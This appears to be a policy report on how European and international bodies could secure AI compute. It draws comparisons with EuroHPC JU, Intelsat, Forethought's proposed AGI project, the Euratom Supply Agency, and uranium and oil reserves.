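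EuroHPC JU has not said how many GPU-hours the 2.5% represents. If its machines held 50,000 GPUs, about twice as many as JUPITER alone, EUROPA could use 1,250 of them, or 11 million GPU-hours over the year. OpenEuroLLM (2025), another project to build European language models, earlier received a similar amount, more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines.

Ownership let EuroHPC JU promise an award of this size without asking a cloud company for a price or competing with the company's other customers. But the award leaves fewer hours for other applicants, at a time when EuroHPC JU is rejecting some of them. If the 2.5% refers to whole machines, the award takes at least 5% of the hours that the EU controls.

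### Who supplies the chips and systems

Three recent orders show how much the owner still depends on its suppliers. The details of HammerHAI come from EuroHPC JU (2026), and those of LUMI-AI from Marchandon.

| Machine and location | Price | Builder | AI chips | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI, Finland | €387.8 million | Bull (France) | AMD | IBM for storage, Nokia for networking |
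| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | €80 million | E4 (Italy) | Nvidia | Dell for servers |
| HammerHAI, Germany | €55 million | HPE (United States) | Nvidia, plus a section with chips from Axelera (Netherlands) | Nvidia for networking, VAST Data for storage, HPE for control software |

European firms build two of the three systems, and the French state owns one of those firms. But all three systems depend on American AI chips. EuroHPC JU chose AMD for one and Nvidia for the others, which protects it against one company's delays or prices, but both companies are subject to the same export law.

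EuroHPC JU has legal tools for this problem. When choosing a supplier, it must consider the security of the supply chain, including the risk of disruption and whether alternatives exist over the machine's life. It may also restrict suppliers for reasons of security or strategic autonomy. These powers help only where a suitable alternative exists. EuroHPC JU could exclude American accelerators from its next tender, but it would then struggle to buy a machine for training large models.

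### Intelsat: joint owners with an American manager

Intelsat went further than EuroHPC JU in that the countries that used its system also owned it in proportion to their use. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Most of what follows comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, which recommends Intelsat as a model for AI and concentrates on its early years, its most successful.

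Members put up capital, paid for the satellite capacity they used and received a return on their investment. The founders estimated each member's use from international telephone traffic. Tying investment to use offsets much of the effect of price rises on members. Suppose a member accounts for 10% of the traffic and holds 10% of the capital. If the organisation charges its users an extra $10 million in total, that member pays $1 million more and earns $1 million more as an owner. The protection weakens when members' shares of use and ownership differ, because a member that uses far more than its ownership share subsidises the others.

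Votes also followed use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. New members together could take no more than 17%, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought gives the resulting American minimum as 50.5%. (The figures do not quite fit, because a 17% reduction would take 60.1% down to 49.9%. The true starting share was probably closer to 61%.)

The United States held a majority of the votes but could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then outvote a united European bloc. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

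Comsat, a private company that the American government had created by law in 1962, had day-to-day control. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat managed the satellites and hired other companies to develop the technology. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The American government also had a monopoly on launch technology, so the other members could own a satellite but could not launch its replacement on their own. Similarly, EuroHPC JU owns its chips but needs an American company to design the next ones.

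The other members had some physical control, because each could own and operate the ground stations on its territory. They had also insisted on negotiating a permanent agreement later, when they expected the American technical lead to be smaller. That agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and began transferring management from Comsat to Intelsat itself. The joint owners did not fully replace Comsat as operator until 1979, fifteen years after Intelsat was founded.

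Intelsat worked well for its early purposes. It launched its first satellite in 1965, covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Then domestic satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables gave its richer members alternatives. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in developed countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in developing countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American political interest in the system. Its members privatised it in 2001.

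A compute body would face that competition from its first day, since its members could already rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It would also start from a weaker position, because private companies own nearly all the GPUs today, whereas the American government had developed much of the satellite technology it offered to share. But the United States now needs TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which gives its partners more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964.

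### Forethought's version for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a body modelled on Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

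Members would invest in the project and share its profits in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. It would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models, much as Intelsat relied on Comsat and its contractors.

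The members would also ban frontier training outside the project. A draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same plan, would require developers to get the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 24,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach that threshold. The ban would hardly affect EuroHPC JU's present machines, but it would stop the leading American companies from training their largest models independently. In return, member countries would have the right to buy frontier chips, which addresses a dependence that neither EuroHPC JU nor Intelsat solved.

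Half of the project's compute would be on American soil and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them after the project had built AGI. With a kill switch, the Netherlands could stop machines in Virginia but could not run jobs on them. The switches would protect a member from being left behind by its partner, but would also give nine governments the power to stop everyone's work. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the idea, and suggests an alternative in which each founder owns a fraction of the GPUs and can destroy only its own.

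The voting rules could give the United States a two-thirds majority on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Only the need for the founders' consent would then restrain it, and the draft treaty omits that requirement. The final version would need to restore it for the smaller owners to have any real say.

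Forethought presents the plan as unfinished, and its author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting investors around the world buy shares in AI companies, and argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI arrives soon. Share ownership would not require a new organisation, but it would give investors dividends and votes, neither of which guarantees computing time.

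### Which refusals remain

When a multinational body owns the machine, the operator loses its best reason to break its promise. A gigafactory operator could profit from reselling public hours whenever prices rose. LuxProvide could not lawfully resell hours on EuroHPC JU's half of MeluXina-AI, or raise the rent on the machine when chips became scarce. It could still charge more for staff or repairs if the hosting agreement allowed it.

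Owning the machines also makes eviction harder. A cloud company can decline to renew a contract and give the same chips to another customer, whereas a host that wanted to end its relationship with EuroHPC JU would still have EuroHPC JU's machine in its hall. The host's engineers could still switch the machine off or favour national users, since they hold the passwords and the keys to the building. The yearly audit should reveal any favouritism, though possibly months after it began.

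The suppliers' power works more slowly. If 5% of MeluXina-AI's GPUs failed each year and an American order stopped the delivery of replacements, about 780 of the 1,008 would still be working after five years. This gradual loss would be much better than losing all rented capacity in a day and would give EuroHPC JU time to look for spare parts or another supplier, though owning MeluXina-AI would not help it obtain its next machine.

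The software could fail sooner than the hardware. An accelerator needs drivers, security updates and programs that distribute jobs among thousands of chips, and HammerHAI will rely on HPE for its control software. If a supplier withdrew, EuroHPC JU could probably keep running the installed versions unless a licence expired, but its engineers would have to fix faults and security holes without the supplier's help. Using open-source software reduces this risk more than owning the hardware does.

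EuroHPC JU still depends on local hosts for electricity. The hosting entity needs a grid connection and money to pay for the power, and the EU covers at most half of the running costs. If a host state cut its contribution, EuroHPC JU could be unable to afford to run a machine it owns.

The host state also keeps its authority over the land, the building and the people who work there. EuroHPC JU is fairly well protected against a refusal by a host, because its hosts are EU member states bound by the regulation and by the Court of Justice. Forethought's project would put half of its machines in the United States, where the other members would have no comparable court unless the treaty created one and the US government agreed to obey it.

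## What can an exclusive right to buy achieve?

A body that cannot afford to own machines could instead seek a law that lets it alone sign valid contracts for compute. Every operator that wanted customers in its member states would then have to deal with it. The Euratom Supply Agency in Luxembourg has held such a right over nuclear fuel since 1960. It has 17 staff, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, and runs no mine, enrichment plant or reactor.

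Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a similar compute agency, but the nuclear agency is the closest existing test of an exclusive right over goods that others hold. That right has worked mainly as a veto over European buyers, because the Agency can stop a utility from buying cheap Russian uranium but cannot make anyone sell it an alternative.

### The Agency's rights under the treaty

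Nuclear fuel passes through several firms. A mine sells uranium concentrate, a converter turns it into a gas, an enricher raises the share of the isotope that splits easily, and a fabricator makes fuel for a particular type of reactor. Article 52 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires equal access to sources of supply for all users in the Community (today the EU's member states). The Agency has two rights for that purpose.

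The right of option lets the Agency buy nuclear material produced in the member states before anyone else can. Producers have to offer their output to the Agency before they use, move or store it. If the Agency declines, a producer may process the material further, or export it with the European Commission's permission, on terms no better than those it offered the Agency.

The exclusive right to contract covers supplies from inside and outside the Community. The treaty's drafters meant the Agency to act as a central exchange, matching users' orders with producers' offers. In a shortage it would share out the material proportionately, so if buyers ordered 1,000 tonnes and producers offered 800, each buyer would get 80% of its order. The Agency must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. If it cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at an excessive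 price, the Commission can let users buy abroad directly for a year.

The Agency may not discriminate between users based on how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. The exception for supplier conditions matters for compute because the treaty accepts that foreign sellers can attach conditions, even though it gives the Agency an exclusive right to buy.

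The Commission supervises the Agency. Under Article 53 it appoints the director general, issues directives and can veto any decision. A buyer or seller who objects to an act of the Agency can appeal to the Commission, which has a month to decide, and then to the EU courts.

Articles 86 and 87 formally go further. The Community owns all "special fissile material", chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium, that its members produce or import under safeguards. But whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to inspections, health rules and the Agency's option. A utility can therefore run its reactor for decades on fuel that belongs to Euratom. Under the American plan of 1946, an international Atomic Development Authority would also have run the dangerous plants. EuroHPC JU's ownership of a supercomputer also gives it more than Euratom gets from owning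 fuel, because it comes with a share of the computing hours.

All these rights depend on governments cooperating. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, France stopped telling the Agency about its transactions in enriched uranium and plutonium in 1965. France argued that the treaty's supply chapter had lapsed because the Council had not confirmed it after seven years. The Court of Justice did not rule against France until 1971.

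### How a uranium contract becomes valid

Suppose a Swedish utility wants uranium from a Canadian mine. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) allow it to invite bids from any producer or trader and negotiate freely. The contract must state the quantity, the price or a formula for it, the place of delivery, the duration and, if the parties know it, the country of origin. Both companies sign the contract and send all the originals to the Agency in Luxembourg within ten working days.

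The Agency then has ten working days to decide, starting once it has all the information it needs. If it agrees, it signs the contract. If it refuses or adds a condition, it has to give reasons, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*. Without its signature the contract is void, so neither company could enforce it in a European court. Later amendments also need its signature, and a contract for more than ten years needs the Commission's permission.

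The Agency calls this the simplified procedure. The companies choose the supplier and agree on the price, and the Agency checks the deal at the end. If the Agency finds that regular supply is in danger, it can switch to a centralised procedure by publishing a decision in the EU's Official Journal. Producers and traders may then supply customers outside the Community only after users inside it have what they need. There is no sign that the Agency did this even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

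The Euratom Supply Agency handled 259 transactions in 2024, including amendments and notifications, which was 17% more than the year before (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025). The Agency does not seem to publish how often it has refused a transaction or used its option, and few refusals are publicly known.

There is little uranium for the option to apply to in any case, because imports meet all of the EU's demand for fresh uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. The Portuguese company ENU had uranium that it could not sell, and complained to the Commission that the Agency had not helped to dispose of it. In *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the European Court of Justice found that the Commission had wrongly failed to answer. The Commission then rejected the complaint, and ENU lost its later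 court cases in 1995 and 1997. A right of option lets the body choose whether to buy, so it does not guarantee the seller a market.

### The Lippe-Ems dispute

The best-documented test of the exclusive right began in November 1993, when Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which ran a German nuclear power station, agreed to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). Both companies were inside the Community, but the price was low and the contract did not name the country of origin. The Agency asked where the uranium came from. BNFL answered on 14 December that it would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia.

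On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on the condition that none of the uranium came from the CIS, directly or indirectly. This meant KLE could not use the contract to buy the cheap uranium it wanted. KLE asked the Commission to order the Agency to sign without the condition, or to make Euratom pay the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

KLE mainly argued that the Agency had to sign any contract that contained the required information, much as a notary would. It also denied that the treaty authorised a "diversification policy", under which the Agency was limiting CIS uranium to 20–25% of supplies. If the Community feared a disruption, KLE argued, it could build up emergency stocks or pay for prospecting instead of forcing companies to buy at higher prices. KLE added that if the Agency objected to Russian uranium, it could refuse BNFL's contract with its supplier rather than KLE's.

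The European Commission rejected all of this in its *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994). It reasoned that the exclusive right included the power to decide whether to conclude a contract, with whom and on what terms, and that letting the companies negotiate was a convenience that did not remove this power. In its view, cheap CIS uranium beyond the common limit would give KLE a privileged position over other users, which Article 52 prohibits. It also cited a 1990 trade agreement with the Soviet Union that required market-related prices, and thought it unfair to let BNFL promise uranium that the Agency would then stop it from obtaining.

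KLE also complained that the Agency had missed its deadline. The Commission had dismissed that complaint earlier in February because it counted the ten working days from BNFL's answer, not from the day the contract arrived.

The Court of First Instance dismissed KLE's claims in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* on 25 February 1997. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 22 April 1999, more than five years after the Agency added its condition. A buyer who thinks this kind of veto is unlawful may therefore wait years for a ruling, even though the agency can stop the purchase within weeks.

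The Agency used its right to stop KLE from buying at a lower price, because the purchase would have made the Community as a whole more dependent on a risky supplier. KLE's complaint about stocks was reasonable, since a reserve can give similar protection while leaving each company free to choose its supplier. But a reserve eventually runs out, and a market that depends on one supplier then still has to buy from it.

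The 20–25% limit did not last. In 2024 more than 40% of the EU's uranium imports came from CIS countries, mainly Russia and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan now mines 38.5% of the world's uranium, so a limit that applied to it as well as Russia would be hard to keep.

### Paks II: a shorter deal with the same seller

The Hungarian case was more political. In January 2014 Hungary agreed that Russia would build two reactors at the Paks power station, lend Hungary up to €10 billion and supply the fuel for 20 years. The Agency refused the fuel contract, and the Commission supported the refusal when Hungary appealed, according to Enerdata's *Euratom approves Paks II fuel supply contract*. A reactor's builder normally supplies the first fuel, but the Agency wants every plant to have more than one supplier in the long run, according to World Nuclear News' *Paks nuclear expansion needs new fuel terms*.

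The Moscow Times' *EU Stands in Way of Hungary-Russia Nuclear Deal* (2015) reported in March that Hungary denied anyone had blocked the project. The two sides then settled on ten years of Russian fuel, the longest term the Agency can accept without the Commission's permission. Hungary submitted the new contract on 7 April and the Agency signed it on 20 April, according to Agence Europe's *Russian-Hungarian nuclear fuel contract approved* (2015).

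Russia kept the construction contract and the first decade of fuel sales, so the veto did not end Hungary's dependence on it. But the veto gave Hungary a chance to change supplier ten years earlier, which Hungary had not requested. Hautala, in *Euratom's contradictory fuel supply agreement decisions*, accused the Agency of inconsistency because it had treated a Russian-backed plant in Finland differently. She calculated that the plant would raise Finland's dependence on Russian fuel from 35.9% to 56% of its nuclear output. Her objection illustrates a weakness of deciding case by case, which lets the Agency consider each buyer's circumstances but will lead a government that loses to suspect that politics decided the outcome.

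### Russian fuel after 2022

The invasion of Ukraine made the problem in the KLE case much larger. Russia's state company Rosatom had about 44% of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, and many Soviet-designed VVER reactors ran only on Russian fuel.

In principle the Commission could have used Article 53 to direct the Agency to refuse every new Russian contract. Metalnomist's *EU Russian uranium phase-out begins* (2025), a trade report from July, said the Commission would do so from August and let existing contracts run. There is no good confirmation that the ban took effect. The Euratom Supply Agency's report for 2024 said the EU had taken no direct measures against Russian nuclear material.

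The Agency used milder methods. It negotiated conditions in more of the contracts that seemed exposed to political risk, and it advised utilities to hold larger stocks and sign long-term contracts with several suppliers. Its director general repeated much of this advice in 2025 (Hübel, in *Security of supply for nuclear materials and services*).

The results differ by stage of production. *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, a vaee newsletter that summarises the Agency's reports, gives the uranium figures up to 2024. The 2025 figures are from World Nuclear News. Nuclear Engineering International gives Russia's share of enrichment for 2022 and 2023, and S&P Global gives the later volumes in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment.

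| Year | Russian natural uranium delivered to the EU | Russian enrichment delivered to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 30% of the total |
| 2023 | 3,419 tonnes (23.45%) | 38% of the total |
| 2024 | 2,185 tonnes (15.63%) | 2.45 million SWU |
| 2025 | 2,346 tonnes (15.98%) | 2.735 million SWU |

Utilities could replace much of the Russian uranium because Canada, Kazakhstan and other countries also mine uranium. Russian enrichment was harder to replace. Russia's share rose in the year after the invasion, and its deliveries grew again in 2025, although S&P Global reports that its market share fell that year. Some of these deliveries came under contracts that the Agency had accepted before the war.

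The Agency also has less power over enrichment. A contract to buy enriched uranium needs the Agency's signature, but when a utility sends its own uranium to be enriched and returned, Article 75 treats the work as a service and the utility only has to notify the Agency. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2006 that enrichment counts as "processing" under that article, according to Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006). The Commission can stop such work abroad only on narrow technical grounds.

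A wider power would probably not have helped much, because the West had too little enrichment capacity to replace Russia's. The French company Orano is spending €1.7 billion to add about 2.5 million SWU a year from 2028, slightly less than Russia delivered to the EU in 2025. If the Agency had refused all Russian enrichment in 2022, utilities would have had to draw on their stocks and compete for whatever other enrichers could spare.

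The VVER reactors show that dependence can fall when another firm is able to make the product. By the end of 2025 all their operators in the EU had contracts with non-Russian suppliers. The Agency had pressed for this for years, but utilities also had the war as a reason to switch, and Westinghouse had a fuel to sell them. Even some of the alternatives have Russian origins. Framatome's planned VVER fuel uses a Russian licence, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*

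### What would change if the contracts were for compute

If a compute treaty copied the Euratom Treaty and replaced "uranium" with "chips", Article 75 would exempt rented compute from the body's control. A developer who rents a cluster sends in data and code and gets back a trained model, much as a utility sends in uranium and gets it back enriched. The body would have to sign purchases of accelerators but would only be notified of rentals. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, so the body would have no say over much of the compute used for frontier AI. A compute treaty would therefore have to cover services from the start.

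Enforcing the rule would then be much harder than for uranium. Fuel has to cross a border and end up in a licensed reactor, where inspectors account for it. In 2024 Euratom's safeguards covered 99.94% of more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material. A Dutch company that rents chips in Virginia imports nothing that a customs officer could stop. European law could void the contract, but the operator could still provide the computing time and the company could pay for it.

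Declaring the contract void could hurt the Dutch company more than the operator. If the operator failed to deliver, the company would have trouble suing to get its money back, because a European court would treat the contract as if it had never existed. The operator would lose little, since it can demand payment in advance and cut off customers who don't pay. The body would therefore need fines for customers, or control over payments to foreign operators. Large companies and public institutions would probably obey such rules, but smaller customers could break them unnoticed.

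An exclusive right over imported chips would work better, because customs officers can stop a rack of accelerators at the border. The law would have to cover imports as well as sales, because an American cloud company might buy chips from Nvidia in the United States and move them to its own data center in Portugal, with no European buyer involved. If the body made this too slow or costly, the company could put the chips in a country outside the treaty and serve Portuguese customers over the network.

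The body would also have to exempt most contracts. Seventeen people can review 259 nuclear transactions a year, but cloud companies have far too many customers for a staff that size to review every contract. Euratom exempts small quantities used in research and requires only quarterly statements about them. A compute body could similarly limit its exclusive right to, say, contracts for more than 1,000 accelerators. It would then have to count related contracts together, or customers would split large orders into small ones.

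Delays do more harm with compute than with uranium, because unsold hours of compute can't be stored. At the end of 2024 European utilities held almost 40,000 tonnes of uranium, nearly three years of purchases, so a utility whose contract the Agency refuses can usually wait for another. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents, each rented at €2 an hour, would lose about €27 million if it stood idle for two weeks while the body considered a contract. The operator could avoid this by submitting contracts before the machines arrive, but a customer with an urgent job would still have to wait.

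A right of option would suit compute better than an exclusive right in one respect, because it applies to capacity on the body's own territory, where courts can enforce it. But if the body can't pay for the capacity, the option only delays the operator's other sales. Buying every hour at that same site for one year would cost about €700 million, more than a third of the €2 billion in firm public funding for all seven gigafactories.

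The veto in the Paks case may be the most useful power for a compute body to copy. Suppose a member government wanted to give one American cloud company all its public computing for 20 years in return for a new data centre. The compute body could insist on a ten-year contract, or on software that also runs on other operators' machines. The government and the company would still have reasons to sign, and the country would get an earlier chance to leave.

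A strict limit on American chips, like the one on CIS uranium in the KLE case, would be much riskier. The Agency could turn away Russian uranium in 1994 because mines elsewhere had plenty to sell. Europe has no comparable alternative source of frontier accelerators, so a 25% limit on American chips would mostly leave Europeans with less compute.

### The bargaining power of a sole buyer

An exclusive right might still pay off if it lowered prices. In economics, a sole buyer is called a monopsonist. It can buy less than it wants at the current price, which leaves sellers with unsold goods and pushes the price down. The size of the fall depends on the buyer's share of demand:

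fall in price ≈ (buyer's share × its cut in purchases) ÷ (supply response + other buyers' share × their demand response)

The two responses are the percentages by which sellers and other buyers change how much they sell or buy when the price changes by 1%. If both are 0.5, which is only an assumption, a 10% cut in purchases has the following effect.

| Buyer's share of world demand | Fall in the world price |
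|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 8.6% |

The EU's share of compute appears to be about 5%. A European body that planned to spend €1 billion would therefore give up €100 million of compute to save less than €5 million on the rest. Even if sellers could not change their output, the price would fall by only about 1%. It might not fall at all while chips are scarce.

The EU has a stronger position in uranium. Its utilities bought 13,667 tonnes in 2024, about a fifth of world demand. But they negotiate separately under the simplified procedure, so the Agency's history doesn't show how much they could save by buying together.

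The formula leaves out direct bargaining with one seller, in which a sole buyer can threaten to take all its business elsewhere. That threat is weaker if the seller has other customers. Nvidia could sell chips meant for Europe to American cloud companies instead, and no European law could make it sell them to a European body on worse terms. A small European chip designer, or a cloud company that serves mostly public offices, would find it harder to replace its European customers. A sole buyer would have the most power over these firms, and might get its best discounts from the companies Europe hopes will make it less dependent.

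## Can compute or data be stockpiled?

The German utility KLE wanted emergency stocks of uranium instead of limits on cheap imports. Such stocks suit uranium well, but a compute body could not stockpile compute in the same way, because unused computing time is lost and stored chips soon fall behind newer ones. It could, however, hold rights over machines that are busy with other customers' work and keep copies of trained models and data.

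### Why an unused hour is lost

A body can stockpile chips, but it can't save unused chip-hours for later. A site with 40,000 accelerators can provide 960,000 chip-hours a day. If it stands idle on Monday, it can still provide only 960,000 on Tuesday.

The chips also need racks, a network, cooling and electricity to run. Chips in a warehouse are an emergency reserve only if a data centre with a grid connection is ready for them. A body that has also paid for the data centre has little reason to leave the chips unused.

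### How fast a reserve of chips shrinks

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, a fixed reserve shrinks relative to them as follows:

share after *t* years = starting share ÷ *g*ᵗ

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a reserve equal to 10% of today's largest run will equal only 2% of the largest run after one year and 0.4% after two, even if every chip still works.

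Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the growth factor. That interval describes the past trend, and growth could well slow. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which can't lengthen forever. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the compute available to a run of fixed length grew by a factor of only 3.2 a year. The leading developers have also expanded faster than world chip production, with the computing power of newly sold chips growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI expects production to constrain these developers more once they use a much larger share of the total.

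| Yearly growth of the largest runs | Reserve today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 3.2 times | 10% | 3.1% | 1% |
| 4 times | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 times | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 6 times | 10% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the reserve loses 84% of its relative size in two years.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the most that Epoch AI had recorded for any model when it compiled that summary. (Developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them.) A tenth of Grok 4's training compute is about 35 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A body would need about 16,000 H100s to deliver those hours within 90 days. To keep the reserve at 10%, it would need 80,000 after one year of fivefold growth and 400,000 after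 two. By comparison, all seven EU gigafactories together must open with only 220,000 H100-equivalents.

Falling prices help a little. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so the cost of maintaining the reserve would multiply by about 3.4 each year instead of five. The improvement is uneven. There was almost none until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A stockpile bought just before such a change would suddenly lose half its value.

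Old chips keep their value better for running models than for frontier training. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a chip becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. An accelerator that draws two kilowatts costs $0.30 an hour to run if electricity is $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Renting an H100 for a year cost far more than that in spring 2026, at $2.35 an hour, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to a summary of *The Great GPU Shortage* (Nishball, Nanos et al., 2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis adds that H100s are still the best value for some training jobs. However, the investor Tunguz (2026) sees depreciation in the widening price gap between two newer Nvidia chips, the H200 and its successor, the B200.

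A stockpile may therefore be most useful for spare parts. If MeluXina-AI lost 5% of its GPUs a year, about 250 spares would replace all the losses over five years without deliveries. This would let EuroHPC JU's existing users continue their work, though it would not help EuroHPC JU catch up with others.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

A reserve works much better when the stored good doesn't age. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says the material does not deteriorate and can safely stay in its steel cylinders for many years.

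The money came from voluntary gifts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that the IAEA raise $100 million elsewhere, according to Arms Control Today (2015). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the United States gave $49.5 million, the EU up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The donors meant this money to cover the purchase and the running costs until 2036.

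The IAEA's board approved its uranium bank in December 2010, and the last uranium arrived in December 2019. Unlike a computer, uranium bought at the start would have been just as good nine years later.

The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, but the Ulba Metallurgical Plant stores it and, under Kazakh law, has the main responsibility for safety. EuroHPC JU and its hosting centres have a similar arrangement. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the IAEA also needed transit agreements with neighbouring Russia and China, and that the French part of the stock took more than four weeks to arrive by truck, ship and a train from Russia. Storage also takes some upkeep. Inspectors tested the welds and valves of all 60 cylinders in 2023 and 2024, according to *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, a Kazakh newspaper report (Vologodskaya, 2026).

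A state can draw on the IAEA's uranium bank only as a last resort. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant, and the state must have failed to find fuel on the market or through another government. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved problems under it. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria, which the board set in advance, so the state does not need to win a vote during the crisis. The state must pay the full cost of restocking before the uranium leaves, and can use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors.

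No state appears to have used the bank. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operator reported no requests, and the full 90 tonnes were still there in January 2026. That is enough to fill one large reactor once or refuel it three times, and the world has around 440 reactors. The bank could help one country whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons, but it would make almost no difference in a global shortage. A small compute reserve would have the same limit and would also need replacing every few years.

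### Oil stocks that companies hold

Governments keep far larger reserves of oil, and often store them in private tanks. Each member of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. A country whose net imports averaged one million barrels a day last year must hold at least 90 million barrels.

IEA members choose who holds their emergency oil, according to the agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. The United States relies on government stocks, Germany on a special agency, and Britain on oil companies, which must keep a minimum amount based on their share of imports or sales. The companies' ordinary commercial stocks count towards the 90-day requirement. In a crisis, the government lowers the minimum and the companies can sell the oil they no longer have to hold. Britain can therefore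 have a reserve without owning any oil, because it can give orders to the companies that own it.

A company with too little oil to meet its stockholding obligation can buy a "ticket" from one with a surplus. For a fee, the seller reserves oil of a stated amount and quality at a stated location, usually for three months, and the buyer may take delivery in a crisis. The seller can't count that oil towards its own obligation. If the companies are in different countries, their governments must first have an agreement that guarantees access, according to the IEA.

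The system had its largest test in 2026, after war in the Middle East cut off much of the region's oil. At the time, members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and industry held another 600 million under government obligation, according to the IEA (2026). On 11 March, members agreed to release 400 million barrels. Provisional figures from the IEA (2026) put the first national pledges at 426 million barrels, with 280 million to come from public stocks, 119 million from companies' obligatory stocks and the rest from extra production.

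Delivery has been slow. About 100 million barrels had still not reached the market in early October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*, a later news report from the United Arab Emirates, says members had by then released 349 million barrels and would reach about 420 million at the end of February 2027. In the meantime the United States had threatened to halt diesel exports to Europe unless European governments did more to bring down prices, even though it shares a reserve system with them and is the largest contributor.

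### Options, emergency priority and stored models

A compute body could adapt both the ticket and the obligation on companies. The costs below assume 16,000 H100-equivalents and, where the body rents them, a price of €2 an hour each.

| What the body holds | Cost of holding it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | About €600 million to buy, at MeluXina-AI's price | They age, and they need a hall |
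| Option on idle machines | €280 million a year | The operator may break the contract |
| Option on machines that others use meanwhile | €84 million a year, if those users get a 30% discount | The same, and the users must stop at short notice |
| Legal right to displace users | Very little until the emergency | It works only where courts can enforce it |
| Copies of model weights | A few disks | They need chips to run |
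| Datasets | Storage, cleaning and labelling | Anyone who obtains a copy can use it |

An option on idle machines is a poor bargain, because the body would pay as much as the chips cost in little more than two years. It makes more sense to let the operator rent the machines at a discount to customers who accept interruption. The 30% is an assumption, and the discount could disappear in a shortage. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's B200 chips, on terms that let Amazon take the machines back.

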